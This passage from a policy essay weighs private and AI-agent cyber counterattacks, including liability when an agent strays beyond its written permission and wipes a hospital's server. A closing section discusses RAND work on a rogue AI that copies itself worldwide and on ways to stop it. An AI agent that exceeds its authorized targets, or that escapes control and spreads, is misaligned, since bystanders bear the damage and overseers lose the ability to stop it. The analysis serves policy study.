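Under these rules, the hospital can sue the company if the company disobeys the directors. But if the directors make the mistake and the company follows their instructions exactly, the hospital may have nobody to sue in the United States. Country C's government could demand compensation under international law, but a private claimant can't force its government to do so.

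Congress already lets the attorney general pay claims that arise abroad from the Drug Enforcement Administration's operations. A similar provision for the cyber programme would need only a few lines.

### The $8 million under three regimes

| | No authorization | August 2026 programme | Letter of marque under S. 5000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent stays within written permission** | No permission exists, so the hospital can sue | Company probably has a defence | Law bars the lawsuit |
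| **Agent goes further** | Hospital can sue | Hospital can sue | Hospital can sue |
| **Bond** | None | At least $1 million, if the departments require one | Amount set by the president |
| **Hospital's right to the bond** | None | None stated | None stated |
| **Lawsuit in country C** | Possible | Possible | Possible |

Crowell & Moring point out that the programme's public text doesn't protect the company from civil lawsuits. The text does little for the hospital either, because the White House memorandum expressly creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government or "any other person". The hospital keeps its existing rights under other laws, but it can't sue merely because the company broke the programme's rules.

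Snell & Wilmer's *White House Memorandum Establishes Framework for Private Sector Participation* (2026) notes that the memorandum gives little guidance on what happens if officials later discover that they identified the wrong attacker. Another law firm, Steptoe, expects companies to want protection from liability under American hacking law, and warns that this protection could leave innocent foreign businesses unable to recover their losses. Companies would have good reason to ask for it, but granting it without a compensation fund would shift the losses from mistakes onto people like the hospital's patients.

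The bond could even reduce what the hospital recovers. If a small contractor has $3 million and forfeits a $1 million bond to the government, only $2 million remains to pay an $8 million judgment. The memorandum specifically aims to include small firms, so this could easily happen. A better rule would pay injured bystanders from the bond first and require insurance for larger losses.

Under S. 5000, the U.S. Senate bill, no one may sue over an act that a letter of marque "expressly authorized". If the letter named only the gang's two rented servers, it would not cover wiping the hospital's server. But if it allowed the company to destroy the gang's tools "on any system the gang uses", the company would argue that the hospital has no case. A court might decide that general wording is not *express* permission to wipe a hospital's server. Still, companies would have a strong incentive to ask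 for broad letters.

### Lawsuits and arrests abroad

None of these American protections binds a court in country C. The best-known case on private hackers who work for governments is *WhatsApp v. NSO Group*. NSO, an Israeli company, sells governments spyware called Pegasus. WhatsApp sued it in California in 2019 for using WhatsApp's servers to target about 1,400 devices.

NSO argued that it shared the immunity of its government customers. The Ninth Circuit rejected this in 2021 because NSO was neither a foreign state nor part of one, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2023. Judge Phyllis Hamilton ruled in December 2024 that NSO violated the CFAA and a similar California law and broke its contract with WhatsApp.

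In May 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp $444,719 in compensation and about $167.3 million in punitive damages. In October Hamilton ruled that the punitive damages were excessive and reduced them to nine times the compensation, or about $4 million. She also ordered NSO to stop targeting WhatsApp. The hospital's loss is about 18 times WhatsApp's compensation, so it could lead to a large judgment even without punitive damages.

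An American contractor sued in country C would be in much the same position as NSO was in California. C's courts don't have to follow the Ninth Circuit, and some countries may give more protection to companies that exercise government powers. But the contractor could not count on that protection. According to *Hencely*, the Defense Department had long told its contractors to research the laws of the countries where they work.

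An American court could enforce a judgment from C against the company. Many states enforce foreign judgments for money if the proceedings were fair, although the company could ask the court to refuse on grounds of public policy.

Its staff also risk arrest. In 2009 a court in Milan convicted 23 Americans in absentia, nearly all of them CIA staff, of kidnapping an Egyptian cleric there. Portuguese police arrested one of them, the former CIA officer Sabrina De Sousa, at Lisbon airport in 2015, and she escaped extradition in 2017 only after Italy's president shortened her sentence. The security manager would face a similar risk if C obtained a warrant for her. A letter from the directors might persuade American diplomats to help her, but C's police could ignore it.

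### Insurance

The company's insurer may refuse to pay for the hospital's loss. Liability policies commonly exclude harm that the customer expected or intended, and California law bars insurers from covering a customer's wilful wrongdoing. If the manager told the agent to erase four servers, the insurer would argue she intended the damage. The company has a better argument for coverage if the agent disobeyed an order to stay inside the company's network.

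General business policies often exclude damage to electronic data, so the company would probably need a specialist cyber policy. Many cyber policies cover attacks on the customer and the customer's failures to protect other people's data, but a planned break-in fits neither description well. In January 2026, the insurance data company Verisk introduced standard clauses that insurers can add to general policies to exclude harm from generative AI. Snell & Wilmer advises companies considering the programme that they may need additional or specialized cover.

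The hospital's own insurer may also refuse to pay. Since March 2023, Lloyd's, the London insurance market, has required its standalone cyber policies to exclude at least state-backed attacks that significantly impair a country's security or ability to function. Wiping one hospital's server would rarely do that, but some policies exclude a wider range of state operations. Under one of those policies, the insurer could refuse the claim because the company had been working for the United States, even though a court had held that the company didn't share the government's immunity.

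## Arguments for and against private delegation

The hospital's $8 million loss shows how much a counterattack can cost a bystander. Whether the benefits could justify that risk depends a good deal on who carries out the counterattack and who chooses the target. There are at least five positions in this debate, and an objection that refutes one may barely apply to another.

### Five positions

Some critics want **no private offensive action**. Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Is “Hackback” Official US Cybersecurity Strategy?*, calls private counterattacks "an incredibly dumb idea" because they punish people whom no court has found guilty. Ronald Deibert directs the Citizen Lab, a Toronto research group that investigates spyware companies. In *The Perils of Privatized Cyberwarfare* (2026), he wants constitutional democracies to jointly outlaw mercenary hacking, but he would still let technology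 companies sue criminals and close their accounts.

Others would let **only government operators** strike back, with companies supplying tools and information. Japan's 2025 laws take this approach. Nicholas Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology comes close to this position in the institute's *Inside the Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026). He points out that companies have long equipped American forces, but that telling them to run the operations themselves is new.

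The August 2026 programme uses contractors under government control. In *Trump's Private Hacker Memo Is the Right Idea* (2026), Tom Uren says he thinks the programme's benefits outweigh its risks, though he wants more oversight and an explanation of who pays. Nikita Shah and Emily Harding of CSIS also support it, with conditions. They want officials to give companies a list of permitted targets, Congress to grant legal protection and reconsider it after a year, and the programme to start with a pilot, such as seizing criminals' cryptocurrency.

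Senator Mike Lee's bill would create licensed firms paid by results. A milder version came out of a meeting of thirty experts at Dartmouth in October 2025. DeSombre Bernsen and Bratus's report on the meeting, *From Chaos to Capability*, proposes public bounties for vetted companies that break into the systems of low-risk targets such as ransomware gangs and cryptocurrency scammers. The government would set the limits and check that companies did not disrupt its own work.

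The last position is **a narrow right for victims to act alone**, which the hack-back bills of 2017 and 2019 would have created. Philip George, a strategist at the security company Merlin Cyber, told Defense One that there is room to discuss "stand-your-ground" laws, which would let a hacked company take down the infrastructure attacking it (*US push to counter hackers draws industry deeper into offensive cyber debate*). Few people in the industry seem to want this. The Dartmouth participants showed very little enthusiasm for operations the government had not requested.

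In *Partners or Provocateurs?*, Seymour and Wales (2025) endorse none of these. They ask policymakers to settle the purpose of the operations before deciding what companies may do and who pays when innocent people are harmed. That order is sensible because a company trying to stop an attack in progress needs limited power to act quickly, while a government that wants to wear down hundreds of gangs needs staff, money and a way to choose targets.

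### Capacity, speed and skill

The best argument for using companies is that police cannot keep up. Uren notes that the FBI can pursue only the highest-priority groups, while the National Security Agency concentrates on foreign intelligence and Cyber Command on war. That leaves hundreds of criminal groups that nobody is pursuing.

New ransomware gangs are easy to start. *America's Private Sector Is Hacking for Godot* (Uren, 2025) describes a criminal called Devman who was working with two ransomware groups in April 2025. By the end of September he had launched his own, using a modified version of leaked code and without outstanding technical skill. Police can do a lot of good by disrupting a few dominant gangs, but they will struggle to pursue dozens of gangs like his.

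Contractors would give the government more hackers, but officials would still have to vet the companies, approve their targets and supervise their work. Government participants at Dartmouth suggested that they might not be interested enough in minor criminals to justify that effort. Congress could also pay for more FBI staff. Leiserson said on the IST panel that he could at least understand the logic of spending billions on contractors to get results within a year, but that he had seen no such budget.

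AI agents increase the need to act against cyberattackers because they let more criminals attack more victims. But they also weaken the case for delegating that work to companies. If one FBI team could use agents to run twenty operations, a shortage of hackers would matter less. The government would instead be short of people to check targets, and hiring a contractor does not give it more of them.

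Another argument for private delegation is that companies can act faster than courts. Criminals make mistakes, such as leaving a control server badly configured, and these openings may close within days. DeSombre Bernsen and Bratus say that companies often notice them first and can act on them quickly. In September 2025, the security company Huntress published a study of a criminal who had downloaded a free trial of its software, which let its analysts watch what he did. When Microsoft sought 2,300 domains used by the data-stealing program LummaC2 in May 2025, it got a court order two days after filing, which is quick for a court. But preparing the case probably took days as well, and some hackers abandon a domain in less than a day.

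Most of the delay in a counterattack comes from checks that any careful operator would need, so a victim acting alone could avoid the delay only by skipping them. Shah and Harding warn that finding out whether a gang has ties to a government could take months of intelligence work. Officials also have to make sure that an operation won't disrupt another one. Leiserson doubts that the August programme can offer both speed and this kind of coordination.

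An agent therefore strengthens the argument for speed mainly while an attack is still going on, and adds little to it for planned campaigns.

Supporters also say that companies have better data and skill. Kevin Spease, who runs the contractor ISSE Services, told Defense One that private companies have "far better expertise" than the government. But Jason Kikta of the software company Automox told the IST panel it was "farcical" to think companies could attribute attacks better than the NSA. They may both be partly right, since a security company sees what happens on its customers' machines and the NSA can intercept foreign communications. Combining their data would help, but a company can hand over its data without carrying out the counterattack.

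The companies with the most data may not want to take part. DeSombre Bernsen and Bratus expect large technology firms to oppose private operations that exploit flaws in their products, because the firms could lose customers' trust. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, most chief executives and boards do not see fighting foreign adversaries as their companies' job. The volunteers may therefore be specialist hacking firms that know less about the victims.

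AI agents weaken the argument from skill, because the government can use capable hacking models too, but they do not weaken the argument from data. An agent working for the FBI would still need to learn from the email company which servers had attacked the company.

### Whether disruption reduces crime

All these arguments depend on the assumption that more operations would reduce crime. Some of the best evidence on this concerns booters, websites that customers pay to flood a target with traffic. Police in several countries seized 49 booter domains in December 2022 and 13 more in May 2023.

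Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, measured the effect with four sets of weekly attack counts. Two came from researchers' decoy machines, one from the security company Netscout, and one from the booters' own published totals. For each set, they compared the number of attacks after the seizures with the number expected from earlier trends and the time of year.

The first wave cut attacks worldwide by 20 to 40 percent, but for about six weeks at most. On one network of decoys, attacks fell from about 45,000 a week to 25,000 and then rose past their old level. The second wave had no clear effect. Even the first wave's effect may be overstated, because attacks often drop around Christmas and the researchers could not fully separate that drop from the effect of the wave.

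Over half of the booter sites seized in December returned, typically within a day, and all the booters seized in May returned, typically within two. But the new sites attracted 80 to 90 percent fewer visitors than the old ones, and 23 of the 48 booters in the first wave never reappeared. Some users became more afraid of arrest. So the seizures hurt individual businesses much more than they reduced the number of attacks.

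A far cheaper measure may have worked for longer. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency spent a few thousand pounds on Google adverts warning people who searched for booters that using them was illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing for about six months while attacks on other countries kept rising, but the effect disappeared soon after the adverts ended.

Ransomware is harder to study because many victims keep quiet. Gangs publish lists of victims to pressure them, and Meurs, Hoheisel and colleagues use these lists to look for the effects of five types of police intervention. The lists are incomplete, since a victim who pays promptly may never appear on one.

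The clearest case is LockBit, which accounted for 25 percent of the victims named on ransomware leak sites in 2023, according to Computer Weekly's *The LockBit takedown one year on* (2025). In February 2024 the National Crime Agency and its partners took over LockBit's systems, then exposed the group's leader and the criminals who worked with it.

- **Attacks:** LockBit's average monthly attacks in Britain fell by 73 percent, according to Dark Reading's *How Law Enforcement's Ransomware Strategies Are Evolving*.
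- **Income:** *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) puts payments at about $53,000 per attack in the United States up to May 2023. The average payout was about $30,000 in 2024, and the figure for 2025 is only about $5,000.
- **Ransomware as a whole:** Attacks kept rising as the gangs Akira, PLAY and RansomHub took over LockBit's share of the market, according to the consultancy S-RM (2025).

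These simple before-and-after comparisons are weaker evidence than the booter study, but the damage to LockBit was large and lasted well over a year. Besides switching off servers, the operation made criminals doubt that the gang could protect them. That required patient infiltration, which companies can help with, and a credible threat of arrest, which depends on powers they don't have.

The evidence therefore gives only limited support to hiring companies to carry out many more quick attacks. The effects are short-lived, but repeating the attacks may not help, since the second wave against booters achieved little. An AI agent could change this by disabling each new site within an hour of its appearance, for months. Nobody seems to have tested that, and the criminals' own agents could keep rebuilding the sites for just as long.

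### Wrong targets and retaliation

Mistaken identity is the oldest objection to hacking back, and Schneier raises it too. *The White House Authorized Private Hack-Back*, by the former head of a company that tested the defences of NATO governments, describes how hard it is even for specialists to avoid mistaken identity. The company had enough money and months of time to identify attackers better than most, but its attribution still "wasn't good enough to shoot on".

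One answer, suggested by participants at Dartmouth, is to start with hackers who face criminal charges or have lost a civil case. That reduces the risk of pursuing the wrong person, but a rightly indicted gang may still be using a hospital's server. AI agents make this objection stronger because they work faster. At an error rate that leads a human team to attack one innocent server in a month, an agent working through a long list could attack dozens in an afternoon.

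Critics also fear that foreign governments will retaliate, but Uren thinks this fear is exaggerated. He points out that WannaCry and NotPetya, the two most damaging computer worms, caused no significant problems for the governments behind them. He also doubts that a government would complain because someone had hacked criminals on its territory, even if the hack disrupted some of the government's own activities.

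The NotPetya attack on Ukraine, which spread through tax software, did about $10 billion of damage worldwide. The shipping company Maersk alone lost at least $250 million. The case suggests that governments tolerate a lot of damage before they escalate, and that companies with no part in the dispute bear much of the cost.

The contractors' own staff could also be in danger. Deibert warns of arrests, sanctions and even assassination, and cites Israel's 2019 bombing of a Gaza building that reportedly housed Hamas hackers. That happened in an armed conflict, so it is weak evidence about contractors who pursue scammers in peacetime. Uren thinks good operational security can deal with the risk. The Dartmouth participants thought ransomware gangs and North Korean hackers were unlikely to threaten researchers' lives, but considered some drug cartels too dangerous. Shah and Harding note that the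 administration classes Mexican cartels as transnational criminal organizations, and they want the FBI to have plans to protect staff.

Using an agent would not protect employees named in the company's records. It would increase the risk of escalation, as Deibert argues, because automated systems could exchange several rounds of attacks before an official understood the first. Strictly limiting what the agent may do would reduce that risk but also make the agent somewhat less useful.

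### Getting in the way of other investigators

A contractor can also ruin an investigation or intelligence operation that it doesn't know about. Leiserson gave the IST panel the example of a company that exposes a Justice Department investigation just before an indictment. The August programme requires agencies to check for such conflicts, and Uren thinks the intelligence agencies will take part willingly to protect their own operations. But *The White House Authorized Private Hack-Back* points out that allied intelligence services are not on the list of agencies to consult. A company could destroy a British agency's access to a server because nobody involved in the process knew the agency had it.

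The same article predicts that foreign security teams and hosting companies will share less information with American researchers if it might end up in a paid proposal for an attack. They often help within hours now because they assume the information will go to defenders. There is no evidence yet that they have begun to share less, but the concern is plausible, and the loss would be serious because so many takedowns depend on their help.

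Companies could lose some of their own powers too. Leonard Bailey, who used to head the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told the IST panel that certain laws let service providers protect themselves in their role as providers. A provider acting for the government may no longer be able to rely on those laws.

An AI agent could make coordination easier by comparing a proposed target with several agencies' secret lists in seconds, if the agencies agreed to that. But it could make coordination harder if it followed a trail to a new machine that officials had not cleared as a target.

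### Profit, imitation and the state's monopoly on force

Deibert expects for-profit companies to see legal compliance as a cost to keep down. He also worries that a company that breaks into computers has a reason to keep software flaws secret, because its tools stop working once the manufacturer fixes them. Until then, everyone else who uses the software stays exposed.

Hardy has the opposite worry, that the August programme is unlikely to attract the talent it needs without a clear financial reward. Somebody has to pay for the work, and governments already buy weapons from companies that make a profit.

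How the government pays probably matters more than whether the company profits. A company that gets a share of each seized wallet has a strong reason to exaggerate the evidence against a target, especially if an AI agent carries out the operation, while one paid a fixed fee for an approved operation has little reason to. Bounties would therefore need something like the old prize courts, which ruled on whether privateers' captures were lawful.

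Other governments may copy the United States in delegating hacking to private companies. Washington opposed such schemes before August 2026, so the former head of a security-testing company could tell officials who wanted a private hacking force that they would have to defend it to the United States. That argument no longer works. In March 2025, American prosecutors charged employees of i-Soon, a Chinese company that hacked for its government and for its own profit. They can still bring such cases, but Washington will now find it harder to explain to the public why its own contractors are different.

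Deibert himself lists Russia, China, Iran and the United Arab Emirates as countries that outsourced hacking, mostly for espionage, even while the United States held back. American allies were interested too. *New Thinking on UK Cyber Effects*, published by the British think tank RUSI in July 2026, has a chapter on legal ways to expand Britain's offensive capabilities through private companies. The American example is therefore most likely to sway governments that were still undecided. AI agents increase the number of governments that could follow it, because a country with few skilled hackers could license a company that runs a downloaded model.

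Some critics would object even if private operations were accurate, cheap and safe, because they think only the state should use force. Deibert argues that outsourcing force lets governments evade responsibility, as Russia did with the mercenary Wagner Group. He was writing in April about destructive operations for the Pentagon, but the August programme excludes uses of force. International law would also treat most of the programme's operations as acts of the United States, which makes responsibility harder to evade.

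The objection is much stronger against letters of marque and against victims acting alone, because in those cases the company decides whom to attack. In 2022, an American security researcher took down North Korea's internet for a few days in retaliation after North Korean hackers targeted him. The FBI found and reprimanded him, according to DeSombre Bernsen and Bratus. Even people who sympathize with him might not want thousands of companies making similar decisions about nuclear-armed states.

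AI agents raise a new form of the objection to private delegation, one that also applies to governments. If an official approves only a broad goal and the agent picks the targets, no public servant has decided to attack any particular machine. Having the FBI run the agent instead of a private company would not solve this unless officials also approved a precise test for which machines the agent may attack.

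### An AI system that spreads by itself

The case for acting on other people's computers would be strongest if an AI system were copying itself from machine to machine and nobody could control it. There might be no criminal to arrest and no single server to switch off. Most of the infected machines would belong to innocent people, so the usual rule against acting on hijacked servers would protect the AI system along with its victims.

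Michael Vermeer's 2025 paper for the research organization RAND, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considers an extreme case in which a rogue AI has spread or is about to spread worldwide and poses an imminent threat to humanity or the survival of the US government. It covers only measures that the United States might be able to take quickly, alone and on a global scale.

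Nuclear explosions in space could produce electromagnetic pulses that damage electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that strongly affecting an area the size of the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 explosions. Ordinary buildings would shield many computers, and damage to power grids could leave people less able to fight back. Other nuclear powers might also think they were under attack.

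Shutting down the internet would slow the system's spread and make it harder for copies to coordinate. One method is to disable the servers at the top of the domain name system, which turns website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organizations run these servers, and nine of them are based in the United States. But many networks keep their own copies of the records, and a capable AI system could use the numerical addresses directly. Disconnecting cables and exchange points would be harder still, because the internet has many alternative routes. None of these methods would delete the AI system from the machines it already occupied.

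Other AI systems could target a runaway AI system more selectively. Vermeer describes two kinds. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto computers and use up the processing power that the runaway system needs. "Hunter/killer" AI would spread in search of the runaway system and remove it. He considers both speculative, since they might fail against a sophisticated opponent or get out of control themselves.

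Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to work reliably, that governments need to plan and coordinate before a crisis, and that preventing such an escape matters most. His first conclusion might need revisiting as AI improves, because better models could make a hunter more effective, though they could also make its target harder to catch.

A well-meant program that removes malware can itself cause harm. In August 2003, somebody released Welchia, a worm that broke into computers to delete another worm, Blaster, and install the Microsoft update that blocked it. Welchia generated so much traffic that it disrupted networks it was supposed to help.

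### Who could authorize a hunter

The law offers several partial answers, and none of them covers every infected machine.

| Source of permission | What it could cover | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Owners | Removal from their own machines | Many owners would be unreachable or slow to answer |
| An American judge | Infected machines in the United States, under a warrant like those for PlugX | The rule is for investigating crimes, and the escape may have been an accident |
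| The August 2026 programme | Foreign criminal groups using such a system | A runaway system with nobody behind it is not a criminal group |
| Japan's 2025 law | Any computer whose continued use threatens serious harm | Operations abroad also raise questions of international law |
| Necessity in international law | Machines in countries that have done nothing wrong | Other states can object if the hunter seriously harms their essential interests |

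Owners' consent would let private companies remove the runaway system from many machines. Many people already run security software that they allow to delete malicious programs, so its makers could delete the system without breaking into those machines. Cloud companies could shut down infected virtual machines under their terms of service. These companies would probably respond fastest, and they would not need a letter of marque or a government contract.

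The developer of a runaway AI system would know the system best but would have no special right to chase it. Kerr's objection to chasing stolen data onto other people's computers also applies to escaped programs. The developer could instead share its technical knowledge with the owners, security companies and police who have permission to act.

Acting on machines whose owners had not agreed would require a government decision. In the United States, the president would almost certainly make that decision if the threat were as severe as Vermeer imagines. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise built on that assumption. Participants played the president's senior national security advisers and had to recommend a response to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

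A president cannot consent to a counterstrike on another country's behalf. Necessity would be the most promising legal excuse for a counterstrike there, but the United States could lose that excuse if it contributed substantially to the danger, for example by letting one of its agencies run the AI system carelessly.

A removal program that spreads by itself is hard to reconcile with any of these permissions, since it may enter a computer before it can identify the computer's owner or country. A safer design would send the program only to machines on an approved list, let each country control its own list, and make every copy expire within hours. This design would be slower than the runaway system, and perhaps too slow to stop it. Governments could recover some of the lost time by agreeing in advance who in each country may approve a removal, and by testing the program together on isolated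 networks.
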